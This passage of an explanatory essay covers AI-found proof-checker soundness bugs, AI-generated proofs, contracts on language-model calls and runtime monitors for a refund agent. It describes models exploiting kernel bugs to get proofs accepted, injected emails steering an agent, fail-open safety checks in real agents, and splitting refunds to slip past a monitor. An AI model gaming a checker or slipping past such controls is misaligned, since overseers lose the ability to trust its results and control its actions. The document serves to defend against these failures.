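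Monniaux and Boulmé observe that academics put much effort into removing the extraction step and the links to OCaml from the trusted base, yet neither had caused a bug. They conclude that systematic tests of the instruction printer would have helped more. They also wrote that "chances seem slim to stumble into a proof checker bug by accident".

### When a model searches for the proof

In a project like CompCert, a bug in the proof checker's kernel would do damage only if it let through a false theorem about a faulty optimisation, the fault was rare enough to escape testing, and the proof looked ordinary enough to pass a colleague's inspection. An honest author is unlikely to meet all of these conditions by mistake.

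By 2026, much of that had changed. Models were writing proofs millions of lines long that no colleague inspected, and they were also good at finding bugs. Lean's kernel was the most affected. On 22 July its developers released a fix for a bug that, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug allowed a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel to make it accept any theorem.

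Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it because the kernel had failed to check part of certain data-type definitions, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released it the same day.

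Many Lean users also run a second checker, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately in Rust. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but a week-old version also accepted the false disproof because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

In response to the incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in computer security to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel and found several, all of which nanoda caught. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists five soundness bugs (ones that let the kernel accept false theorems) and one possible one, including the two from July. Only two of the five affected users of comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking suspicious proofs, and only if they hadn't added a checker such as nanoda.

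Rocq, the proof assistant behind CompCert, has had bugs too. People using Claude found some in its kernel in March 2026, and in August Red Hat (2026) recorded another, again in the check that recursive functions terminate.

None of this shows a model hitting a kernel bug by accident while honestly trying to prove something. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to. So the judgement about accidents may still be right, but it depended on nobody looking for such bugs, and looking has become easy. A model under pressure to get a proof accepted doesn't need bad intentions to find one, since the proof only has to pass the kernel.

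The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

### Bugs beneath a correct proof

A program with a valid proof of correctness can still crash. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved its main functions correct. Among other things, they proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

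*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the verified program. The experimenter first removed all theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, which made over 105 million attempts with varied inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code and described the program as one of the most memory-safe it had analysed.

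It did find two bugs elsewhere. The code that reads ZIP archive headers, about which nobody had proved anything, could crash when a file contained a false size. The other bug was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory. It affected every version of Lean up to then, and a fix was awaiting approval at the time of writing.

In principle, someone can write the missing proof about archive headers. The runtime bug is harder to guard against, because every theorem about a running Lean program assumes that the runtime works. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) reports another runtime bug, in a low-level function that cuts up text. The bug made Lean display its usual marks of approval next to an absurdly short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although the kernel's rules were not at fault. It affected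 all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in the first test release of 4.34.

### Can more checkers restore trust?

The usual remedy is to check a proof with several programs written by different people. Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, was unconvinced by this practice and, in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), compared it to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't start either. He wrote, two days after the report of the Collatz bug, that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

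Paulson would prefer a smaller kernel than Lean's. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, whereas systems such as HOL Light derive such rules from a few basic axioms. The derivation is tedious, but a mistake in it can't produce a false theorem.

The bugs Selsam found are counterexamples to Paulson's claim about checkers, since nanoda caught every one. They are somewhat artificial, because people were hunting for bugs at the time and nobody was relying on a false theorem. The Collatz case also supports both sides. Two checkers failed, but their failure required two separate bugs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof.

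A second checker helps only if it doesn't share the first one's bugs. lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because Mario Carneiro, who wrote it, had copied the kernel's design for that part. Carneiro was also proving lean4lean correct, and de Moura expects that the proof would have exposed the bug once it reached that part.

Joachim Breitner took that route with another checker, con-leche, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote con-leche and proved that whatever the checker accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people used con-leche to check it.

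The official Lean kernel checked the proof of con-leche, but a bug in that kernel matters here only if the proof relied on it. Bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime are a bigger worry, since con-leche depends on both. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, refines con-leche's checking algorithm. Lean's runtime and Rust's are unlikely to share a bug, so a proof that passes both checkers is fairly safe from bugs in either runtime.

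Lean now includes four additional checkers, and a single command runs them all. For people developing other checkers, Lean Kernel Arena provides a public test suite with 140 tests that a checker should accept and 97 that it should reject. De Moura acknowledges that the current way of using outside checkers doesn't scale to very large proof projects, such as one with more than 50 million lines of Lean.

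### Someone has to read the theorem

Adding more proof checkers can't establish whether a theorem means what its readers think. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The formal version deliberately replaced the requirement that the two primes add up to the target with a subtraction that Lean rounds up to 0 whenever the result would be negative. As a result, 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the flawed statement is true.

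Statements can also mislead without any such trick. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. Of 290 results that came with Lean code, the code for about 38 didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it covered the main theorem.

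Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, which makes the remedy practical. But a statement includes every definition it uses. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem of twentieth-century algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

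With a careful reader and several checkers, few things must still be trusted, and the model that wrote the proof isn't one of them. The Lean Language Reference lists the soundness of Lean's logic, the tool that coordinates the checks, the sandbox that isolates untrusted code, the absence of a bug common to all the checkers, and the theorem statement.

### What the shop has to trust

The same exercise works for the support agent, but it has to start from a particular guarantee, because a part that must be trusted for one guarantee can be harmless to another. One such guarantee is that the agent never refunds more than 100 euros unless a manager has agreed.

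If the model can issue refunds directly, almost everything is in the trusted base, including the prompt, the weights, the software that runs the model and the code of the refund tool. A badly worded prompt, an injected instruction or a rounding difference on a busy server can break the guarantee.

The shop can change this by letting the model only propose refunds. Ordinary code then compares each amount with the limit and, if necessary, looks for the manager's approval before it pays. The table shows which parts the shop must trust in each case. The last column covers a different guarantee, that every refunded order actually arrived damaged.

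| Part | 100-euro limit, model pays directly | 100-euro limit, code checks each proposal | Only damaged orders, code checks each proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | yes | no | yes |
| Weights | yes | no | yes |
| Software that runs the model | yes | no | yes |
| Refund tool and payment service | yes | yes | yes |
| Code that checks proposals | none exists | yes | yes |
| Written policy, including the number 100 | yes | yes | yes |
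| Record of the manager's answers | yes | yes | no |
| Customer's account of the damage | no | no | yes |

As far as the limit is concerned, the model is now in the same position as CompCert's register allocator. Whatever errors it makes, the worst result is a proposal that the code rejects. If the code allows one refund per order and 40 orders are open, unapproved refunds on them can't exceed 4,000 euros, even if a customer's email completely controls the model. Before the change, the only limit was what the payment service would allow.

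The model can still make expensive mistakes within the limit, such as paying 80 euros for a mug that arrived intact or refusing a refund that the customer deserves. The last column has so many "yes" entries because the code can't check the damage.

It is also easy to put the model back into the trusted base by accident. This happens if the code accepts the model's *report* that the manager agreed, instead of reading the answer from the manager's own account. It also happens if the model has another way to get to the money, such as a password for the payment service in a file it can open.

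Most of CompCert's bugs came from routine code at the end, where an approved instruction became text. This suggests that the shop's remaining bugs will be in the similar step between the check and the bank. If one piece of code converts euros to cents and the next converts them again, an approved refund of 80 euros becomes a payment of 8,000 euros. Work on the prompt would not find this bug, but a few tests with small amounts would.

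### The world model is trusted too

CompCert's theorem is about a mathematical model of a processor, and real processors may differ from it. The developers of CompCert-KVX ran into such a difference with a special instruction that reads from memory. According to the processor's manual, the instruction returns 0 if the address is invalid, so they put that into the model, and the proofs succeeded. But CompCert's semantics treats an address as invalid if it lies outside a program's variables, whereas the processor treats it as invalid only if it lies outside the larger pages that the operating system has assigned. Until the developers corrected the model, it guaranteed 0 for a read just past the end of a variable, when the processor could return whatever was stored there.

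A bigger gap between processor models and real hardware went unnoticed for years. Coopersmith (2026) recalls in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, that formal proofs gave no protection from the hardware flaws Spectre and Meltdown, because processors did things that the models excluded. Monniaux and Boulmé recommend that developers test CompCert's processor model against real hardware. Others have done this for a formal description of ARM processors, using the manufacturer's test suite.

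In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose extending the method far beyond processors. An AI system would come with three components: a *world model* that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* that states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. This approach adds the world model, but not the AI system itself, to the trusted base.

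The structure resembles Leroy's, in which a function W stands for the outside world. Let 𝒲 be the set of all the worlds that a world model allows. The guarantee for an AI system A is then

∀W ∈ 𝒲: every behaviour of A in W meets Spec

If the real world is in 𝒲, the guarantee applies to it. A compiler proof can let 𝒲 contain nearly every possible world, because the compiler only has to preserve what the source program would have done in the same world. The 100-euro limit requires almost as few assumptions about the world, because it holds whatever customers write. But "the agent refunds only damaged orders" is false in a world where customers send convincing photographs of other people's broken mugs. To prove it, the shop would have to exclude that world from 𝒲, and the guarantee would then depend on no customer doing this.

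Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that verification can't rule out the most serious threats from AI, because proofs are about symbols and these threats involve bodies, societies and physical settings that nobody can model or measure precisely enough. Engineers can test a model of a processor by running millions of instructions on the chip and comparing the results, but they can't test a model of a country or its people this way.

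Dalrymple and colleagues offer guarantees relative to the world model, not certainty about reality. The model can include uncertainty, and other people can inspect and dispute its assumptions. This improves on an unexplained assurance that a system is safe, but the assumptions may still be false.

A better reply is that a world model only has to allow for whatever happens, without predicting it, so a cautious modeller can make 𝒲 very large. A bridge engineer, for example, assumes that any combination of lorries up to a certain weight may cross, rather than forecasting each one. But a larger 𝒲 makes the guarantee harder to prove. If 𝒲 lets customers lie whenever they like, the shop is back to an agent that never pays. The programme will work where somebody can find a 𝒲 large enough to contain reality and small enough to permit a useful system. Such sets exist for bridges and processors, but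 there is little evidence of one for human behaviour in general.

Operators can also compare the model with events while the system runs, and switch to a simpler, safer mode when something happens that the model excluded. This works if they can recover from the first such event, as a shop can when one false claim reveals a new kind of fraud. A laboratory may not be able to recover if it discovers a virus's unexpected behavior the same way.

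The British research agency ARIA funds work in this direction. In its current programme thesis, Ammann (2026) notes that AI agents write software much faster than anyone can verify it, and expects the same gap to open in science, engineering and other kinds of decision-making. The programme aims to use AI to speed up both mathematical modelling and formal verification. A proof checker can reject an AI's bad proofs, but a bad world model is harder to reject, because it may be consistent and support every proof built on it, and only observation can reveal that it is wrong.

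The shop could build a simple world model from last year's claims and might find that 95% of customers who reported damage were telling the truth. But those customers had to convince a person, and the figure may well fall once customers learn that the new agent pays 80 euros without asking for a photograph.

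## What contract can a program impose on a call to a language model?

Comparing each proposed refund with the 100-euro limit tests one property of the model's reply. To rely on the agent, the shop has to decide what else its program should require of a reply, and what must be true before the program sends a request. Programmers wrote such requirements, called contracts, long before language models existed.

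### Preconditions and postconditions

The usual notation goes back to Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). In its modern form, a Hoare triple is written

{P} C {Q}

and means that if P is true before the code C runs, Q is true when C finishes. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. Hoare's main example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r:

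r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := q + 1)

The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r < y. The equation is true at the start, when r equals x and q is 0. Each iteration of the loop subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, so the right-hand side does not change. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, so r < y at the end.

Hoare reads the triple with the proviso "provided that the program successfully terminates". If y is 0, the loop runs forever and the triple is still true, so termination needs a separate proof.

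Once someone has proved a triple, other programmers can rely on it without reading the code, and can replace the code with anything that satisfies the same triple. A postcondition is useful even without a proof because, as *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) explains, a testing tool can use it to judge the output for any input the tool generates.

*Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) bases a method for everyday programming on triples. Meyer compares a routine to a courier in Paris. The customer must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. Similarly, the caller must ensure the precondition and the routine must ensure the postcondition. A false precondition therefore indicates a bug in the caller, and a false postcondition indicates a bug in the routine. Because each condition has one responsible party, Meyer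 opposes checking it twice, arguing that the extra code leads to more bugs.

### Why a model call has no useful postcondition of its own

Hoare assumes that a program's text is enough, in principle, to deduce everything the program will do. But when a program calls a language model, the program's text determines only the request. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write such a call as M(π(x)), where the program inserts its data x into a prompt template π and the model M returns a reply. Asking for an amount below 100 makes some replies more likely but doesn't rule out the others. A programmer can prove little about the bare call beyond the fact that any reply will be text. As Weng and colleagues put it, the postcondition holds only where the program checks it, never by construction.

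With a check, the guarantee is exact again. Let V(x, y) be a test that ordinary code can perform on the data x and the reply y. Then this triple holds:

{P} y := M(π(x)); if V(x, y) then accept y else fail {if the program accepted y, then V(x, y)}

The program can accept a reply only after the test succeeds, so the proof requires no knowledge of the untrusted part, just as with a verified validator. The rest of the program can then rely on V without testing it again, as Meyer recommends.

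Meyer's method needs one adjustment for calls to a language model. He treats a false postcondition as a bug, and his language, Eiffel, lets programmers switch off automatic contract checking. A wrong reply from a model is an expected event, so the program must check the postcondition in ordinary code that always runs.

Meyer discusses a similar case, in which a program reads a whole number from a person at a keyboard, using an outside routine that its programmers can't change. If the person types something else, the program prompts them again. After five failed attempts, it reports the failure to its caller. Meyer contrasts this with a textbook's square-root routine that printed a message when it received a negative number and then returned as if nothing had happened, even though, as he points out, its caller might be calculating the path of a missile.

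### The refund agent's contract

Weng and colleagues divide the contract for a model call into three phases. Preconditions restrict when the program makes the call and with what data. Prompt constraints shape the request. Postconditions restrict which replies the program accepts. Each clause also has one of three levels of assurance:

- *Prompt-only*: the clause appears in the request, but no code tests whether the reply obeys it. A mistake by the model or an injected instruction can break the clause.
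- *Code-checked*: the program tests the clause and rejects or repairs whatever violates it. Only a bug in the test can break the clause.
- *Capability-bound*: nothing the model writes can violate the clause, because the agent lacks the means.

The refund agent's contract might contain the following clauses, each with the strongest assurance the shop can give it.

| Phase | Clause | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
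| Before the call | The sender's address belongs to a customer account | code-checked |
| Before the call | The model can look up only this customer's orders | capability-bound |
| Before the call | The model can propose refunds but not pay them | capability-bound |
| In the prompt | The model uses the email as evidence, not as a source of rules | prompt-only |
| After the call | The reply is a proposed refund, a question to the manager or a refusal, in an agreed form | code-checked |
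| After the call | The order exists and belongs to this customer | code-checked |
| After the call | The amount is above zero and, with earlier refunds, does not exceed the price paid | code-checked |
| After the call | The amount is at most 100 euros, or the manager has approved it | code-checked |
| After the call | The goods arrived damaged | prompt-only |

Code can check the order and the amount against the shop's database, which has no record of damage. The program could require a photograph, but ordinary code can only confirm that the customer attached a file. A second model could examine the photograph, but its answer would be another model reply with no postcondition.

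Even when code can check a clause, the clause may stop being true before the program acts on it. In Meyer's example, a program finds space in a queue, but another program takes the last place before the first adds its item. Similarly, if a customer sends two emails about one mug and two copies of the agent handle them at the same time, both may find that the shop hasn't refunded the order, and both may issue a refund. To prevent this, the program has to check the order and record the refund in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

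An agent that refuses everyone would still satisfy every clause, so the shop could pass refusals to an employee. Rules that cover several calls, such as a monthly maximum per customer, need a runtime monitor.

If a reply fails a check, the program can follow Meyer's keyboard example: send the error back to the model and try again a few times. If the replies still fail, it can hand the email to an employee without paying anything.

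### What programs check in practice

Weng and colleagues looked for such contracts at 496 call sites, the places where a program builds a request to a model and uses the reply. The sites came from 40 popular open-source agents, including the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI, several personal assistants and a trading system. Reading the code shows which checks exist, but a missing check leaves no trace. The researchers therefore had AI agents reconstruct two contracts for each call, in four steps:

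1. One agent read the code and described what the call had to achieve, without mentioning the existing prompt format, parser or checks. Its description had to stay true if a programmer replaced all of them.
2. Another agent, which saw only this description, wrote the expected contract. For every clause, it had to give a concrete failure that the clause would prevent, and the clause couldn't exclude any legitimate reply.
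3. A separate agent saw only the code and listed the constraints that the program enforced.
4. The last agent compared the two contracts.

The 496 sites produced 917 kinds of output. Of these, 48 per cent either could determine what the program did next or ran as code. In 73 per cent of those cases, no person saw the output before it took effect.

The programs failed to meet 63 per cent of the expected constraints. In most of these cases they checked the property, but only for some values or on some paths through the code. Only 5.3 per cent of the call sites met their whole contract, although 82 per cent had checks both before and after the call.

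The figure of 5.3 per cent is so low partly because a site fails if it misses even one clause. A typical contract had four clauses, and if programs met each one 37 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 2 per cent of sites would meet all four. The median site met a third of its clauses.

Many existing checks concern the form of a reply. After a call, programs most often extract the usable part of the text or retry after an error. They much more rarely check that a value belongs to an allowed set or range. Programs also rely on the model to meet some requirements that code could easily enforce. The prompt in TradingAgents, the trading system, specifies at most eight market indicators with exact names, but the code only checks that the reply contains a request to use a tool.

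STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles, has a particularly weak check. It asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests either "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code rejects the topic if the reply starts with "No" and approves it otherwise. It therefore approves the topic if the model replies "no" in lower case or "I can't help with that." Approving a topic only when the reply is exactly "Yes." would fix this.

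Gemini CLI has an optional safety check that makes a similar mistake. It asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the code returns "allow". Two later safeguards would block the action if the check signaled a failure, but they receive an ordinary approval. Like the square-root routine in Meyer's textbook example, the check does not report its failure to its caller.

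Most of the 1,697 gaps are less harmful than these examples. The researchers screened them by hand and found 290 that an attacker could exploit or a model's own mistake could trigger. For 114 of these, enforcing the missing constraint would remove or reduce the danger. Those 114 gaps involved 60 distinct mechanisms. Tests triggered 38 of the mechanisms, 36 of them with a real model. Some needed no attacker. For example, in all five test runs of an assistant called JARVIS, the model chose a tool that the program hadn't offered, and the program accepted it.

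The researchers then wrote patches of 1 to 366 lines. These stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases but completely blocked only 23 of the mechanisms. Blocking some of the others would have required a judgement about meaning that code can't make, much like the clause about damage.

Of the 22 mechanisms that didn't trigger, 15 failed because the model or its provider's safety layer refused to produce the harmful value. Weng and colleagues warn developers not to rely on such refusals, since a different model may not refuse.

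### Could the AI analysts have biased the results?

All four agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping them apart stopped the agent that wrote the expected contract from copying the program's omissions, but the agents could still overlook the same failures. If GPT-5.6 Sol tends to overlook a certain kind of failure, the expected contract lacks a clause for it and the study counts no gap. If the expected contract includes clauses that a competent programmer wouldn't require, the study counts too many gaps.

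Three of the researchers reviewed the agents' work and made 17,428 judgements. Those who reviewed the expected contracts didn't see the code either. But they mostly assessed finished clauses instead of writing their own contracts, and it's easy to approve a clause that seems plausible.

How well the reviewers agreed depends on the statistic. Gwet's AC1 and Cohen's kappa both measure agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. AC1 was between 0.91 and 0.99 at every step, but kappa was as low as 0.33 when reviewers judged whether a description was free of implementation details.

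An invented example shows how AC1 can be high while kappa is low. Suppose two reviewers each approve 95 of 100 items and object to 5, but only 2 items draw objections from both. They agree on 94 items, which gives an AC1 of 0.93 and a kappa of 0.37. Weng and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa can be low when almost every item is correct. That is a fair reason, but the review was meant to find the faulty items, and a low kappa means that the reviewers often disagreed about which those were. A third reviewer settled the disagreements, but this step could not catch errors that both reviewers had missed.

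To test for one possible bias, the researchers left out 48 descriptions that reviewers had flagged as too close to the code. The share of unmet constraints changed by less than one percentage point. The exploits are the firmest result, because the researchers carried them out by hand on the programs' real code. The figures of 63 and 5.3 per cent depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's assessment of what each call needed, and another analyst would probably get different numbers.

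### Restricting the reply as the model writes it

A program can also prevent some bad replies instead of rejecting them afterwards. Before each token, constrained decoding works out which tokens could come next under a given grammar or schema (a description of the fields a reply must have and the type of value in each). It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest:

p′(next token) ∝ p(next token) × [1 if the token is allowed, otherwise 0]

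The shop could use a schema in which the action is "refund", "ask manager" or "refuse", the amount is a number, and the order is one of this customer's order numbers. The model then can't return an order number that doesn't exist.

Restricting a model's replies can hide the fact that it would usually have said something else. Suppose STORM allowed only the replies "Yes" and "No", and that without this restriction the model would start with "I" in 90 per cent of cases, as in "I can't judge this", with "Yes" in 6 per cent and with "No" in 4 per cent. Constrained decoding rules out "I" and scales up the other two probabilities, so the model approves the topic 60 per cent of the time. Allowing a third reply, such as "Unsure", would let the program recognise these cases.

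A reply can also fit the schema but be wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting information from texts, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4's replies fitted the schema 99.3 per cent of the time, but only 79.8 per cent of the values in them were right. The scoring was strict, counting "United States" as wrong where the reference had "American", and the researchers switched off reasoning where they could. Newer models may well do better, but checking a reply against a schema cannot show whether it gives the right order number or the number of another order by the same customer.

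Researchers disagree about whether restricting the form of a reply makes its content worse. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports large losses in small models. Enforcing a schema increased the share of valid replies from 61.5 to 100 per cent, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7 to 11.0 per cent. In a calendar task, accuracy fell from 91.5 to 48.0 per cent. In one case, the request was for a 30-minute meeting, but the model produced a valid entry for 180 minutes.

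*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measures the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. In six open-weight models, asking for a format reduced accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it reduced accuracy by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format, but one of those three did much worse when forced to use formats other than JSON. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) finds that significant effects appear on tasks that strain a model's abilities. It also cites an analysis that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

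Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that enforcement can't reduce the chance of a correct answer under certain conditions. Let P(Y\*) be the probability that a model gives the correct answer Y\*, after a fixed prompt and fixed reasoning. At each step t on the way to that answer, let Zₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens before scaling. If the constraint allows Y\*, its new probability is

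P(Y\*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y\*)

because no Zₜ is greater than 1. In their experiments with eleven open models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format stayed the same. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4 per cent, came from constraints that used knowledge of the task, such as requiring exactly four letters when the answer must have four.

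The proof fails if the constraint excludes the correct answer. If the shop's schema allowed refunds of up to 100 euros but had no option to ask the manager, the model could not respond correctly to a refund request for a broken 120-euro vase.

Ray's calendar result is hard to reconcile with this proof. The small model's replies already fitted the schema every time without enforcement, so constrained decoding should have removed almost nothing. The two setups probably differed in some other way, such as the prompt or the spacing and field order that the decoder permitted.

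Despite these differences, the studies support letting the model reason freely and constraining only its final reply. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy this way. Nguyen and colleagues tested one such method that added fewer than 15 tokens per reply, although checking the allowed tokens at every step also takes computing time.

The shop should still check the finished reply in its own code. Providers' schema modes can reject a schema for being too large or for using unsupported features, as they did with some schemas in the tests that *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) describes. And if the shop rents its model, the provider's software enforces the schema, so the shop would also have to trust that software if it didn't check the reply itself.

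### When the check misses some errors

The triple for a checked call guarantees V, the property that the code tests, but V often only approximates the property that matters. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's replies are wrong, and that the check accepts 5 per cent of the wrong ones and all of the correct ones. Of 10,000 replies, 1,000 are wrong, and 50 of these pass the check along with the 9,000 correct ones. About 0.55 per cent of the 9,050 accepted replies are therefore wrong.

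In general, if w is the share of replies that are wrong, m the share of wrong replies that the check misses, and f the share of correct replies that it rejects, then the share of accepted replies that are wrong is

wm / (wm + (1 − w)(1 − f))

If the check also rejects 10 per cent of the correct replies, the share of accepted replies that are wrong rises only slightly, to 0.61 per cent. The bigger problem is that the program throws away 900 correct replies. The model's error rate has a much larger effect on the share. If half the model's replies are wrong and the check rejects no correct ones, 4.8 per cent of the accepted replies are wrong. A new version of the model can therefore make the accepted replies less reliable even though the check hasn't changed.

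Retrying after a rejection can also increase the share of accepted replies that are wrong. If the model's mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next, the share stays at 0.55 per cent. But it rises if the model always misreads the same 1,000 difficult emails and the check has a fresh 5 per cent chance of missing the error each time. With up to five attempts, the chance of accepting a wrong reply to one of these emails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The program then accepts about 226 wrong replies along with the 9,000 correct ones, so 2.4 per cent of the accepted replies are wrong.

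An average miss rate can also hide one kind of error that the check never catches. Of the refund agent's 1,000 wrong replies, 950 might name the wrong order or too large an amount, and the code would reject them all. The other 50 might be refunds of up to 100 euros for goods that arrived intact, and the code would accept every one. The overall miss rate is still 5 per cent, but for false claims of damage it is 100 per cent. The share of wrong refunds will therefore grow as more customers make such claims.

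## What can a runtime monitor guarantee about an agent?

Checks on a model's reply cover one reply at a time, so they can't detect that a customer has reported a fifth broken mug in a month. Detecting this pattern requires a runtime monitor, a program that watches a system's actions as they happen and can block or correct them. A monitor records earlier events, so it can enforce rules about their order and number.

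### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out the limits of the simplest kind of monitor, which checks each step before a program takes it and halts the program if the step would break a rule. This monitor has no information about what the program will do later or would have done with other inputs.

Suppose the rule is that a receipt must follow every refund. Right after a refund, the run breaks the rule, although the next step may repair it. If the monitor allows the refund, the agent may stop before it sends the receipt. If the monitor halts the agent, no refund ever goes out. An enforceable rule must therefore never reject an unfinished run that a later step could repair. Write P(τ) for "the rule accepts the run τ", and τσ for τ followed by further steps σ:

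¬P(τ) ⇒ ∀σ: ¬P(τσ)

The rule must also reject every bad run after finitely many steps, or the monitor would never have a moment to act. If σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ, then

¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃i: ¬P(σ[..i])

The monitor observes only one run, so whether a run breaks the rule has to depend on that run alone. Rules that meet all these conditions are safety properties. They require that something bad never happens, and any violation is evident after finitely many steps. Schneider proves that a monitor that can only watch a run and halt it can't enforce any other kind of rule.

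### A monitor for large refunds

The rule "no refund above 100 euros before a manager approves that order" is a safety property. An automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as events arrive, can enforce it. Every order starts in the state "unapproved".

| State of the order | Next event | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| unapproved | refund of at most 100 euros | allows it |
| unapproved | manager approves this order | changes the state to "approved" |
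| unapproved | refund above 100 euros | blocks it |
| approved | any refund | allows it |

In one example run, the manager approves order 17, the agent refunds 200 euros on it, and then the agent refunds 60 euros on order 18. The approval moves order 17 to "approved", so the monitor allows the 200-euro refund. Order 18 is still unapproved, but the monitor allows its refund because 60 euros is below the limit.

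In a bad run, the manager approves order 17 and the agent then tries to refund 200 euros on order 18. The monitor has no approval recorded for order 18, so it blocks the payment. An automaton with a single state for the whole shop would have allowed the refund because the manager had already approved order 17.

Temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, expresses the rule in one line. The symbol □ means "at every step" and ◇⁻ means "at some earlier step":

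□(refund(o, a) ∧ a > 100 ⇒ ◇⁻ approve(o))

The variable o ties the approval to the order. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this form for agents in general, so that an irreversible action on any object requires an earlier approval for that object.

The monitor enforces only what the rule states. The agent could refund a 180-euro vase in two payments of 90 euros, and the monitor would allow both. To prevent this, the shop has to change the rule so that the monitor adds up all refunds on an order.

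Every payment must also pass through the monitor, and the agent must not be able to change the monitor's records. Schneider warns that a rule about sending messages works only if its author has found every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

### Emails that need an answer

The shop may also want every email to get an answer eventually. This is a liveness property, a requirement that something good happens at some point. An unfinished run can never show that this requirement has been violated, because an agent that has left an email unanswered for a month may still answer it tomorrow.

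A 48-hour deadline makes the requirement a safety property, because an unanswered email violates it at a definite moment. A halting monitor still can't enforce it, because the deadline will pass even if the agent is stopped. Schneider uses such a deadline to show that some safety properties are unenforceable. If the deadline is instead 20 of the agent's own actions, the monitor can enforce it by halting the agent before the twentieth, but the customer still has no answer.

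Monitors that can insert or suppress actions are more powerful, and researchers have proved that they can enforce some requirements that aren't safety properties. The shop's monitor could forward every email still unanswered after 47 hours to an employee. That would guarantee that the email is forwarded, but not that the employee answers it.

### ContrAgent

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that applies these ideas to language-model agents. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent's actions. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid refund limits, and the guarantee that the agent stays within them.

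Both parts are formulas in a temporal logic for finite runs, with operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The formulas combine simple tests that ordinary code can decide, such as whether the agent called the refund tool, how often, and for what amount. After each step, a contract has one of three verdicts:

- FAIL: the agent has broken the guarantee, and no continuation can repair it.
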